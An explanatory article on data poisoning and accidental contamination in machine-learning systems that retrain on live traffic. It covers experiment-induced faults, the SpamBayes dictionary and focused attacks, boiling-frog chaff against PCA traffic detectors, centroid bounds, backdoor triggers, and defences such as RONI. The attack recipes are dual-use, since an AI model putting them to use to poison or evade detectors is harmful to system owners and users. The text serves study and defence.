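# Data poisoning and contamination from experiments in live machine-learning systems

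## How live traffic becomes training data

Contamination is the presence of wrong or misleading data, whatever the cause, in the material a model learns from or reads. Data poisoning is contamination that someone causes deliberately to change how the model behaves. Both can affect any dataset, but they take a particular form in production systems, which serve real users. Many companies log what their deployed model did and how users reacted, then train the next version on that log. A change to the live system therefore also changes what later models learn, whether it comes from the company's own experiments or from outsiders.

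A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. A training algorithm fits the parameters to examples, such as emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", and these examples are the training data. Training can be repeated after release. A pipeline is the chain of software steps that turns raw data into a released model. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) studied 3,000 pipelines at Google, which trained more than 450,000 models over four months. The average pipeline updated its model seven times a day, and about 1% of pipelines did so more than a hundred times a day.

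A production experiment is any trial change that a company exposes to live traffic, such as a new ranking formula, a redesigned rating button, or a release to a few users. Companies have good reason to run these trials. *Testing in Production*, lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University's 2024 course on machine learning in production, presents unseen data from real users as the ultimate test of a model, because the data that developers hold back for testing may not resemble what users send. The trouble comes from untested changes, which here means changes released before anyone has checked how they affect data on which a model will later train. A new page layout can pass every ordinary software test and still be untested in this sense, because those tests were written to check the page.

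### From a request to a new model

*Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the full cycle from live traffic to training data in LEAP, a Meta service that helps choose hardware for the company's AI training jobs. When an engineer submits a job (the request), LEAP predicts how fast it would run on each available type of chip and returns a ranking by speed per unit of cost (the response). A scheduler then places the job, treating the ranking as a preference. The system stores the job's measured speed (the outcome) and configuration in a job history. Every night, a pipeline fits a new model to the last 30 days of that history, about 750,000 job attempts, and tests it on the following day's jobs. The job launchers pick up the new model automatically, with no change to their code.

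The 30 days are the training window, the span of past data that each retraining reads. With daily retraining, consecutive windows share 29 days of data. Xin and colleagues describe the same arrangement for a video service, where each block of data holds one day of user interactions and each training run reads the most recent blocks.

LEAP's outcomes are easy to measure with a clock. It is harder to establish whether a playlist was good or a translation correct, and CMU lists four ways to attach an outcome to a logged prediction. A company can pay people to label a sample. It can ask users to report errors, but it should expect few reports, most of them complaints. It can watch what users do next, such as whether they edit an automatic transcript. Or it can wait for the outcome, as with a weather forecast for next week. The cheap methods are often weak proxies. Users who say nothing leave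 much the same record whether the answer was good or bad, so some wrong labels enter the log even when all the software works.

The cycle can run faster for language models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer. Cursor serves the model to users, collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from their sessions, and converts their reactions into a reward signal, the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise. It then adjusts the model's parameters, tests the new version and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

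Companies usually check a retrained model before releasing it. In the Google study, only one retraining in four led to a deployed model. The others failed a validation check, did no better than the model already in service, or ran into a limit on how often the pipeline may release. So a contaminated model does not automatically reach users at every company, and whether it does depends largely on what the checks measure.

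A job that runs on one type of chip leaves no measurement of how it would have run on another, so LEAP's rankings influence which measurements the next model can learn from. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because a model's outputs shape the data used to train its successor. The effect is fairly weak in LEAP's case. Over six days in August 2026, only about a fifth of jobs ran on the chip that LEAP ranked first, because available capacity often determined the choice instead. A recommender that fills a user's whole screen has much more influence over future training data, since people cannot click on what they never saw.

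### Which experiments leave records behind

An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions on live users, and each version is an arm of the test. Records from both arms normally enter the training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how this affects recommendation systems. When users in one arm start to engage more with recent content, their clicks also train the algorithm that serves the other arm. Users there then see and consume more recent content too, even though nobody changed their algorithm. A company can avoid this mixing by giving each arm its own log. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) compares the two arrangements in simulation and finds that separate logs remove the distortion but leave each model with less data. Sharing data also biases the comparison between the arms.

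A canary release exposes a new version to a small share of traffic before wider release. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the purpose as gaining confidence that a change has no ill effects before more users receive it. CMU's slides describe the usual automation, in which the system rolls back to the old version if quality measures fall and otherwise raises the share step by step to 100%. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases*, the book edition of the same chapter, treats canarying as effectively an A/B test. Canarying also affects training data in the same way. Canary users' requests pass through ordinary logging, so their records enter the training data with everyone else's unless the log marks which version served them and the training job filters on that mark. A rollback stops serving the faulty version to users but does not remove the records it produced.

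In a shadow test, the new version runs on live inputs, but users see only the old version's outputs. Their clicks and complaints are therefore reactions to the old version, and the ordinary log looks as it would have without the test. The shadow version's outputs normally stay out of the training data because they have no user reactions attached and serve mainly for comparison. However, Karkala's online guide *Production Testing & Experimentation* lists collecting data for future training among the uses of a shadow deployment. One practitioner's guide is only slight evidence of common practice, but it is enough reason not to assume that a shadow test leaves the training data unchanged.

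### Two routes to harm

In the first route, the experiment itself generates the bad records. Suppose a trial layout pushes the "buy" button off the screen on small phones. Purchases from those phones stop, the log fills with products that people viewed and did not buy, and the next model learns that phone users dislike them. Each record accurately describes what happened, but it misleads the model because the training data doesn't show that the button was missing. A fault in the logging code can also produce misleading records without any user noticing, and so can a change that leaves one input stuck at −1, which once caused an outage at Google. Filters for bad rows catch only values that are recognizably wrong. LEAP's pipeline drops rows where the measured speed is missing or zero but removes no outliers, so a wrong but plausible number would go straight into training.

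In the second route, the bad data comes from other people, through a channel that the experiment opens. A company might add a thumbs-down button and feed the clicks into training, or let a chatbot learn from strangers' messages. The data then depends on who uses the channel and why, and the company may see nothing wrong while only its well-meaning early users know the button exists. The US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes an industrial case. Plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation, because sensor readings drift over the years. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining, so that the detector later ignores a real attack.

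The two routes need different fixes. Switching off a faulty layout stops the bad records it produces, but the company has to guard a channel it wants to keep for as long as that channel stays open.

Bad data can also do harm without any training. Operational data is what a deployed system reads while it works, such as input features, retrieved web pages, posts, and stored memory from earlier sessions. A false web page can mislead a chatbot that retrieves it, even though the chatbot's parameters have not changed. Deleting the page fixes the next answer, but deleting a bad training record does not change a model already trained on it. NIST similarly distinguishes attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage.

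The same record can be both a training example and an input to later predictions. LEAP predicts a job's speed partly from how fast earlier runs of that job went, and each published model includes a snapshot of those past speeds. When Askari and colleagues shuffled the average past speed among jobs, accuracy fell by 36.7 percentage points, more than for any other input. One wrong measurement would therefore become a training example for the next model and also enter the snapshot, where it would be used as an input whenever the job comes back.

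### Accidents, attacks and what attackers want

Authors disagree on whether an accident can count as poisoning. In the security literature, poisoning is deliberate. NIST defines poisoning attacks as adversarial attacks during the training stage, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires deliberate injection with intent to manipulate the model. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) opens with a firm whose promotional emails keep landing in a customer's spam folder. This might be an accident, or a competitor might have flooded the customer with spam containing the firm's name until the filter learned to treat the name as a sign of spam. Only the competitor's attack would be poisoning in the paper's sense. Other writers use the word for any bad data that spoils a model.

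The distinction between an attack and a bug matters for defence because an attacker, unlike a bug, may study the validation checks and choose records that pass them. The loose usage is still partly justified, since training on a given set of wrong records has the same effect whoever wrote them, and an engineer who discovers them may not know for weeks whether someone planted them.

Researchers sort attackers' aims into three types, which Cinà and colleagues illustrate with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. The crudest aim is general degradation, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning and NIST calls an availability attack. The attacker swaps dog and parrot labels until the classifier makes more mistakes on everything. This can take many records, and NIST notes that it is usually detectable as a drop in ordinary performance figures.

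A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs, such as classifying one particular dog as a parrot, without affecting the model's general performance. NIST describes such attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against". Subpopulation poisoning is a variant that targets every input sharing some features, such as all customers of one kind. It requires little knowledge of the model, and the number of bad records needed is proportional to the size of the group. NIST cites an impossibility result on defending against it.

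A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker might put a yellow sticker on a small percentage of the training pictures and label them all "parrot". The trained classifier then classifies ordinary dogs correctly but mistakes any dog with a sticker for a parrot. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) attributes the effect to a strong correlation the model learns between the trigger and the attacker's label. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and later inputs. This requirement may be easy to meet on a service that trains on its own traffic, because a user who can add records to the training data can generally send requests later too.

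### A ten-day fault in a thirty-day window

A faulty experiment can accidentally have an effect like that of subpopulation poisoning. The damage is hard to see because the corrupted records are a small share of the training data. Suppose an experiment corrupts every record from 5% of traffic for 10 days. If traffic is steady and the model retrains from scratch at the end of each day on the last 30 days of data, the corrupted share when the experiment ends is 5% × 10/30, or about 1.7%.

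Now suppose the 5% is one whole country. Its records make up 5% of the window, and those from 10 of the 30 days are bad, so a third of what the model learns about that country is wrong.

| End of day | Faulty days in the window | Share of all training data | Share of the country's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 10 (experiment ends) | 10 | 1.7% | 33% |
| 30 | 10 | 1.7% | 33% |
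| 35 | 5 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 39 | 1 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

After the experiment is switched off on day 10, the spoiled share of the training data stays at its peak for almost three weeks, until the first bad day drops out of the window on day 31. The first clean model comes on day 40, 30 days after the experiment ended, so ten days of fault contaminate 39 models in a row. Rolling back to the model from before the experiment helps for only one night, because the next retraining uses the same window. Someone has to remove the bad records, and for that they need data lineage, a record of where each training example came from and which models used it.

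If the experiment had drawn its 5% at random from all users, bad records would still make up 1.7% of the total, but every country would have about 59 good records for each bad one. With the experiment concentrated in one country, that country has only two good records for each bad one. A model that receives the country as an input, or a proxy for it such as language, can learn the fault as if it were a fact about the people who live there.

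Overall accuracy can hide a drop in a small slice of traffic (a subset such as one country or device type) because it is an average weighted by volume. LEAP's headline accuracy, for example, averages the accuracy on each type of job, weighted by that type's share of job attempts. Its median over 30 nights was 77.0%, and single nights ranged from 73.5% to 80.6% with no reported problems. If accuracy fell by 20 points on a slice that made up 5% of such a system, the headline would fall by one point, and Askari and colleagues treat differences of one or two points as inconclusive. If accuracy on the slice fell to zero, the headline would go from 77.0% to about 73.2%, just below the worst of those 30 nights.

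The test data can hide the fault too. If a pipeline tests each new model on the latest day's traffic, some of the test records will be corrupted while the experiment is running. A model that has learned the fault then scores well in the affected country because it reproduces the fault. Scores there drop only after the experiment has ended and the test data is clean again, and by then the people who ran the experiment may have moved on.

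One remedy is to report accuracy separately for each slice, and CMU's slides advise checking whether mistakes are uniform across populations. This should work for a large country, but small slices have too little data. LEAP handles about 660 types of job on a typical day, and on the day Askari and colleagues analyze, the 560 rarest types together supplied 22% of attempts, an average of roughly ten each. Accuracy measured on ten attempts varies widely from day to day even when nothing is wrong.

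A longer training window dilutes bad data but keeps it for longer, since each bad record is used in as many daily retrainings as the window has days. With a one-day window, all of the country's training data is bad while the fault lasts and clean one day later. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* shows a distortion disappearing in this way once a model that trains only on the previous day's data no longer uses the affected log. With a one-year window, the same ten days make up 0.14% of all records and under 3% of the country's, but they stay in the training data for a year.

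The 30 days are also a best case, because the calculation assumes that each model is trained from scratch and that traffic returns to normal when the fault ends. Some of the pipelines in Xin and colleagues' study start a new model from an earlier one's parameters, so the effects of bad records can persist after the records themselves are gone. Composer's training adjusts the existing parameters every few hours, so a bad batch has no set date after which it stops affecting the model. The feedback loop can also prolong the effect. By day 40, users in the affected country have spent 39 days responding to models that misjudged them, and the new model learns from the log of those responses, which counts as clean in the table.

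## 2006–2012: The first attacks on filters that retrain on incoming traffic

Researchers first studied poisoning in spam filters and network intrusion detectors, because the people these systems had to stop also produced some of their training data. A fixed list of forbidden words goes out of date once spammers change their wording, so in the early 2000s filter developers turned to statistical filters that keep learning from new mail. *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (Zdziarski, 2008) recalls that most people in the field expected such filters to defeat spammers because they adapted. By 2008, Zdziarski thought that spammers and filter developers were instead caught in a cycle of responding to each other. Intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of a break-in, also need retraining, because normal traffic changes with the time of day and the programs people run. A detector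 trained on old traffic raises alarms about harmless new activity.

An attacker can influence a filter that retrains on incoming traffic without breaking into it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) describe the attacker's access in terms of file permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission for the existing training data, but anyone who can send traffic has "append" permission.

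### Causative and exploratory attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave the field its early vocabulary. A causative attack, now usually called data poisoning, alters a model by changing its training data. An exploratory attack probes a trained model for inputs it gets wrong, without affecting training. Either can be an integrity attack, which makes the system accept something harmful as normal, or an availability attack, which makes the system too error-prone to use. Either can also be targeted or indiscriminate.

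A causative integrity attack would train an intrusion detector to treat one particular break-in as ordinary traffic. A causative availability attack would train it to block so many legitimate connections that the administrator switches it off, which also leaves the network open to attack.

Barreno and colleagues warned that continual retraining makes causative attacks easier, because each retraining gives an adversary another chance to influence the model, and a gradual attack may be hard to detect. They proposed several defences, which they described as speculative. One was to test the detector on a set of known intrusions after each retraining to check that it still catches them. Another was to build more prior knowledge into the model so that new data influences it less. They acknowledged that this makes the model harder to mislead but also less able to adapt.

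Kearns and Li had already considered an adversary who chooses the training errors. They proved in 1993 that a learner can't in general keep its error rate below ε unless the adversary controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9%. There were also a few attacks on working prototypes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes one by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that looked for machines behaving as if infected by a worm and wrote blocking rules from their traffic. Chung and Mok had a machine scan the network until Autograph marked it as infected, then send packets that resembled legitimate requests to a particular service. Autograph responded with rules that blocked the service's real users.

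Spammers seem to have preferred exploratory attacks. According to Huang and colleagues, most known attacks on deployed spam filters disguised suspicious words or padded a message with innocent ones. The causative attacks of these years were demonstrations by researchers, so they show what an attacker could do but don't indicate how often such attacks occurred.

### Poisoning a spam filter with correctly labelled spam

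In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, the Berkeley group behind the taxonomy, tried a causative attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they assumed an organization that trains one filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, perhaps every week.

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). It starts from the raw score

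P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w).

A word that has appeared in only two or three emails would get an extreme raw score by chance, so the filter mixes the raw score with a starting guess x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets how much the guess counts. For a new message, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines those scores into a message score, using a standard statistical test that treats the words as independent. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

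For example, suppose a filter with x = 0.5 and s = 1 has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. A supplier's name appears in 10 of the legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is about 0.05. An attacker then sends 101 spam emails containing the name, and the filter trains on them. The name now appears in 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to about 0.90. The same attack on a common word found in 250 legitimate emails and 25 spam emails would raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.33. As Huang and colleagues point out, the scores of rare words are the easiest to shift, but each rare word is also less likely to appear in the messages the attacker wants to block.

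The attacker gets around this trade-off by sending all the words at once. In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, each attack email contains a whole dictionary. The victim correctly labels these emails as spam, so checking the labels would find nothing wrong, but after training, the filter treats ordinary words as evidence of spam. Nelson and colleagues restricted their attacker to emails that the victim labels as spam, and let it control only the message bodies, not the headers. They note that an attacker who could also get emails labeled as legitimate might do more, such as bringing spam into the inbox.

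Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built from Enron's mail with spam added. Each filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email. The researchers judged that with this many attack emails, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. This helps spammers, because users who switch off the filter see the advertisements.

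The attack was larger than its 1% share of the messages suggests. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so at 1% they contained roughly three times as many. A limit on the length of training messages would have stopped this version of the attack, but it would not have stopped a patient attacker who sent shorter emails.

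Nelson and colleagues' second attack, which they call a focused attack, needs no such bulk. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer can send the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the rival's name, products and employees. They tested the attack on 20 legitimate emails, adding 300 attack emails to a clean inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's label for it changed in 60% of cases. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The sample is small, but the results show that rough knowledge of a message can be enough to block it.

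### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures each message's effect on the filter before adding it to the training data. They drew 20 emails from the existing pool as a trial training set and 50 others as a validation set. They trained the filter with and without the candidate message and counted how many more of the 50 it misclassified when the candidate was included. They did this for five random draws and rejected the candidate if the average increase in errors was large.

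The trial set has to be small for this to work, because a single email makes little difference to a filter trained on 10,000 messages but has a clear effect in a set of 20. Every kind of dictionary email lowered the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam emails lowered it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between those numbers separated the two groups perfectly. The experiment was preliminary, and the gap isn't wide, because some ordinary spam also looks quite harmful in such a small trial set.

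RONI, which rejects training emails that reduce the filter's accuracy on a validation set, failed against the focused attack, which aims to block a particular future email, such as a rival's bid. The bid has not arrived yet, so the validation set contains nothing like it, and an attack email that affects only how the filter classifies the bid passes the test. Overall accuracy can similarly hide a fault that affects a single country. RONI also tests emails one at a time, so it works better against a few very destructive emails than against an attack in which each email does slight harm. It also needs a reasonably clean pool of emails from which to draw the validation set.

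The group's other defence recalculated the filter's two cutoffs after every training, on the theory that an attack raises all scores without changing their order. The filter then stopped marking legitimate mail as spam. But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

On the SpamBayes mailing list that April, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the broader attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

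### Poisoning a traffic detector a little each week

Many of the researchers who showed that an attack could make SpamBayes block too much also showed that a detector could be trained to let an attack through. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that monitors a whole backbone network for sudden floods of traffic, such as denial-of-service attacks. They used data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites, that recorded the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes.

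Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few shared patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns by identifying the directions in which the data varies most. The detector used four of them. It subtracted their contribution from each new measurement and raised an alarm if the remainder was large.

An attacker who plans a flood along one route can prepare for it a week ahead by sending junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route in varying amounts. Because PCA captures variation, the next retraining shifts the learned patterns towards that route. When the flood comes, the patterns account for much of it, and the remainder may stay below the alarm level. Switching the chaff on and off at random worked to some extent, but adding it when traffic at the entry point was above its average worked better. This second method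 requires the attacker to monitor only the traffic at that point.

The detector missed 4% of the floods when it was trained on clean data. It missed about 8% when the attacker had added an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route, and 24% when the attacker had added 10%. A week of 10% extra traffic therefore made a flood six times as likely to go undetected.

A patient attacker can do better by starting small and sending more each week. Each retraining makes the poisoned traffic part of what the detector treats as normal, so a larger amount stands out less the next week. The researchers named this the boiling frog strategy. An attacker who raised the volume 5% a week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Huang and colleagues compare several schedules, with weekly growth from 1% to 15%. Fast growth raises the evasion rate considerably within a few weeks,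 while slow growth takes many weeks to get as far but is harder to notice. An operator who compares each week only with the one before may never see an increase large enough to investigate.

The team had already found that using more than four patterns did not help. A year later, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) defended the same detector by replacing ordinary PCA with a robust version. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring distances from the average, so a few large spikes can strongly influence the result. A robust method limits that influence, and an attacker has to change much more of the traffic to tilt the patterns as far. The robust detector resisted the chaff well and raised significantly fewer false alarms than the poisoned original.

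In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues analysed a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, another backbone network, and found PCA difficult to tune even without an attacker. The 4% and 24% figures therefore apply to one configuration on one network. The direction of the effect is more general, since any method that looks for variation will be affected by an attacker who adds it.

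### How far a stream of bad points can move an average

Spam scores and traffic patterns are too complicated for a simple formula for the effort an attack takes, but Barreno and colleagues and, later, Kloft and Laskov found one for a very simple detector. The detector represents each event as a point and stores the mean of n past points as its centre. It accepts a new point as normal if the point lies within a distance r of the centre, and it trains only on points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a point well outside this radius.

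The attacker in this analysis knows where the centre is. Kloft and Laskov think this is realistic, since someone who can watch the same traffic can compute roughly the same mean. The attacker does best by placing each point on the straight line from the centre to the target, at distance r from the centre. The detector would reject a point further out, and a point in any other direction would move the centre less far toward the target.

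Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data. When the first attack point arrives, the mean covers n + 1 points and moves by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the distance moved, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for i gives about n(e^D − 1) attack points. To move the centre by one more radius, the attacker must multiply the total amount of data by e, or about 2.7, because the earlier attack points stay in the data and reduce how far each new point moves the centre.

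Now suppose every new point enters with the fixed weight 1/n, however much data came before it. Each update moves the centre 1/n of the way towards the new point, and older points gradually lose influence. Each attack point shifts the centre by r/n, so D = i/n and the attacker needs only nD points. For n = 1,000, the numbers of attack points needed are as follows.

| Distance to move the centre (radii) | Attack points if the detector keeps all data | Attack points if each new point has weight 1/1,000 |
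|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov prove both results, but their own contribution was the case in which old data loses its influence. Barreno and colleagues had already published the exponential result in 2006. Kloft and Laskov credit it to Nelson and Joseph and give a new proof.

They also looked at other rules for discarding old points. If a random old point is removed, the attack needs nD points on average. When the stored point nearest to the new one was removed in simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and faster when each point had more dimensions, even though this rule preserves the variety of the data. A strict sliding window, which always drops the oldest point, is worse for the defender than the table suggests, because the genuine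 points that hold the centre back are the first to leave. By the same arithmetic, moving the centre five radii then takes about 2,700 attack points instead of 5,000.

How often the detector retrains also affects how many points an attacker needs. Barreno and colleagues calculated the minimum for an attacker limited to a set number of retrainings, against a detector that starts with no genuine data. Their formula gives at least 3,125 points to move the centre five radii in six retrainings, but only 198 in ten and about 55 with no limit on retrainings. Each retraining moves the detector and its edge, so the attacker can place the next points further out.

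### What genuine traffic does to the attack

In all these calculations, only the attacker sends data. Kloft and Laskov went on to ask what happens when genuine points keep arriving, and the answer is much better for the defender. Let the attacker supply a share ν of the points in the fixed-weight detector. An attack point pushes the centre outwards by 1/n of a radius. A genuine point, which on average lies at the original centre, pulls it back by D/n. The pushes and pulls balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the centre can't on average move further than

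D = ν/(1 − ν),

however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20% by 0.25. Moving it five radii, the case that costs 5,000 points in the table, would take 83% of the traffic.

This cap holds only if the detector keeps accepting genuine points. As the centre moves, some genuine points fall outside the radius and set off false alarms. They also stop pulling the centre back, which makes the attack easier. Kloft and Laskov add a rule that stops the updates and reloads a safe earlier version once the false alarm rate exceeds a set limit, and they prove that the cap stays almost the same if that limit is low. They suggest holding back new training data for a period such as 24 hours, until there is enough of it to estimate the false alarm rate.

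They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack generated with Metasploit, a tool for testing network security. The attacks lay only about 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. An attacker with full control of the traffic needed to overwrite at most 35% of the training points to get an attack accepted. When genuine traffic was also arriving, the formula predicted that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

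At such short distances, keeping all the data adds little protection. At 0.18 radii and n = 1,000, an attacker needs about 197 points against a detector that keeps everything and 180 against one that forgets. When the detector keeps everything, the number of points needed grows exponentially with distance, but this matters mainly for targets far outside the normal range, and the web attacks in this test were close to it. The share of traffic an attacker had to supply was a more useful obstacle. Kloft and Laskov expected that supplying 5% or more of the requests to a busy site could cost an attacker more than the break-in was worth. On a small site, or in a small part of a large one, it might cost very little.

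A model that forgets old data can follow real changes in mail or traffic, but an attacker can use the same flexibility to shift the model. A short training window removes bad records sooner after an accident has ended, but it also gives each bad record more weight, which helps an attacker who keeps sending them. Kloft and Laskov recommend a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but it also makes the detector slower to adapt.

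### What later work changed

The early studies depended on models simple enough to analyse by hand. In 2012 *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended the attack to a more powerful classifier, which separates two classes by the widest gap it can find. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data. It concedes that the second assumption is generally unrealistic, but an attacker could substitute similar data from the same source. Later researchers analysed models that adjust their parameters slightly with each batch of data, as most neural networks do. The effort needed to attack these models can't be calculated with a formula as short as nD.

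Huang and colleagues also expanded the taxonomy, adding privacy attacks, which extract confidential information from a model, to integrity and availability attacks. They stressed that one attacker can both corrupt the training data and choose the later inputs. The chaff attack already worked this way, using junk traffic to prepare for a later flood. Backdoor attacks, which also require control of both training data and later inputs, later became a separate category.

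Research on poisoning also moved beyond security software. Designers of spam filters knew that some of their incoming data came from opponents, but by 2016, when Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter, companies were inviting the public to talk to systems that learned from the conversation.

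## 2014–2023: Faulty code and feedback loops spoil training data without an attacker

Unlike spam filters, most large prediction systems that retrain on live traffic have no apparent attacker, but their engineers found that routine software work could also spoil the data. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) collected the problems they had met at Google. Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems build up a kind of debt that is hard to find by reading the code, because data partly determines how the systems behave.

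"Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt" calls one principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs its inputs against each other, so when the values of one input shift, retraining can change how much the model relies on all the others. A team can test for this when it changes its own model, but it has much less chance to do so when the change happens in somebody else's system.

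### How a change in one system reaches another's training data

A hidden feedback loop connects two systems that influence each other only through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page where one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews beside them. Suppose the reviews team tests longer reviews on a tenth of users, and those users spend more time reading and click on fewer products. The missing clicks are logged and used as signs of low interest when the product model is retrained, so its next version ranks the affected products lower for everyone. The product team changed nothing and has no reason to check what the reviews team was testing.

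The two systems can belong to different companies. In the paper's other example, two investment firms each run a model that predicts the stock market, and no engineer can inspect both models. A bug in one firm's model changes what that firm buys, which can change how the other firm's model behaves.

Loops of this kind are hardest to find when they work slowly. If the product model retrains once a month, the effect of the longer reviews may show up weeks after the experiment ended. For direct loops, in which a model influences its own future training data, Sculley and colleagues suggest showing some items at random or keeping some data free of the model's influence. Neither helps much in the reviews example, since a randomly chosen product still appears beside a long review.

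Teams also use the output of each other's models without saying so. A model's predictions often go into a log or file that other teams can read, and an engineer with a deadline will use whatever data is available. Sculley and colleagues call such a reader an undeclared consumer. For example, a shop's fraud team might use the marketing team's "likely to buy" score as an input. Marketing then runs an experiment that scores 5% of users on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusts its own software to match. Everything marketing checks still works, but the fraud model now trains on a mixture of two scales. Marketing couldn't have warned the fraud team because it didn't know they used the score.

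Fixing an error in an input can harm a model that uses it. If a score has always been too high, a model trained on it will have learned to adjust it downward. When someone fixes the score without announcing it, the model keeps adjusting a number that is now right. Retraining helps only gradually, because the training window contains both versions of the score for a while. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, which force other teams to identify themselves, and frozen copies of a signal that stay in use until someone has vetted the update. Frozen copies go out of date and need maintenance.

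Code left over from old experiments can also corrupt training data. The easiest way to try an idea on live traffic is to add a branch to the production code, such as "if this user is in test 12, compute the input the new way". The branch often stays after the test ends. Ten such branches allow 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone will test. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which by their figure lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. In their account, the losses came from trades and did not involve bad training data, but a leftover branch can also write to a training log. If someone reuses the number 12 for a new test, the old branch runs again for the new test's users and logs the input as the old test defined it, in records that look normal.

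Engineers still have to work around a fault after they find it. Sculley and colleagues' examples of awkward settings include an input that was "incorrectly logged from 9/14 to 9/17". Every training job that reads data from those dates needs an exception for them. Undeclared consumers need the same exception, but nobody can notify them.

### An input stuck at −1

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes an outage at Google that began when an engineer reorganized some of the code behind a live model without intending to change what the code did. The new code contained a bug that set one integer input, or feature, to −1 for a slice of traffic. The model kept answering requests, though less accurately for that slice. The system logged those requests with the faulty value, and the log became the next day's training data. The training code raised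 no error because −1 was a valid value for the feature. Each retraining therefore used more faulty records, and this would continue until someone found the bug.

The usual checks can miss such a fault, as an invented example shows. Suppose the feature is a shopper's number of previous purchases, with −1 for guests who have no account. Guests and new customers buy something on 2% of visits. Returning customers, who make up half of traffic, buy on 10%, so the average is 6%. The bug then marks everyone in a slice of traffic as a guest, and the model predicts 2% for all of them.

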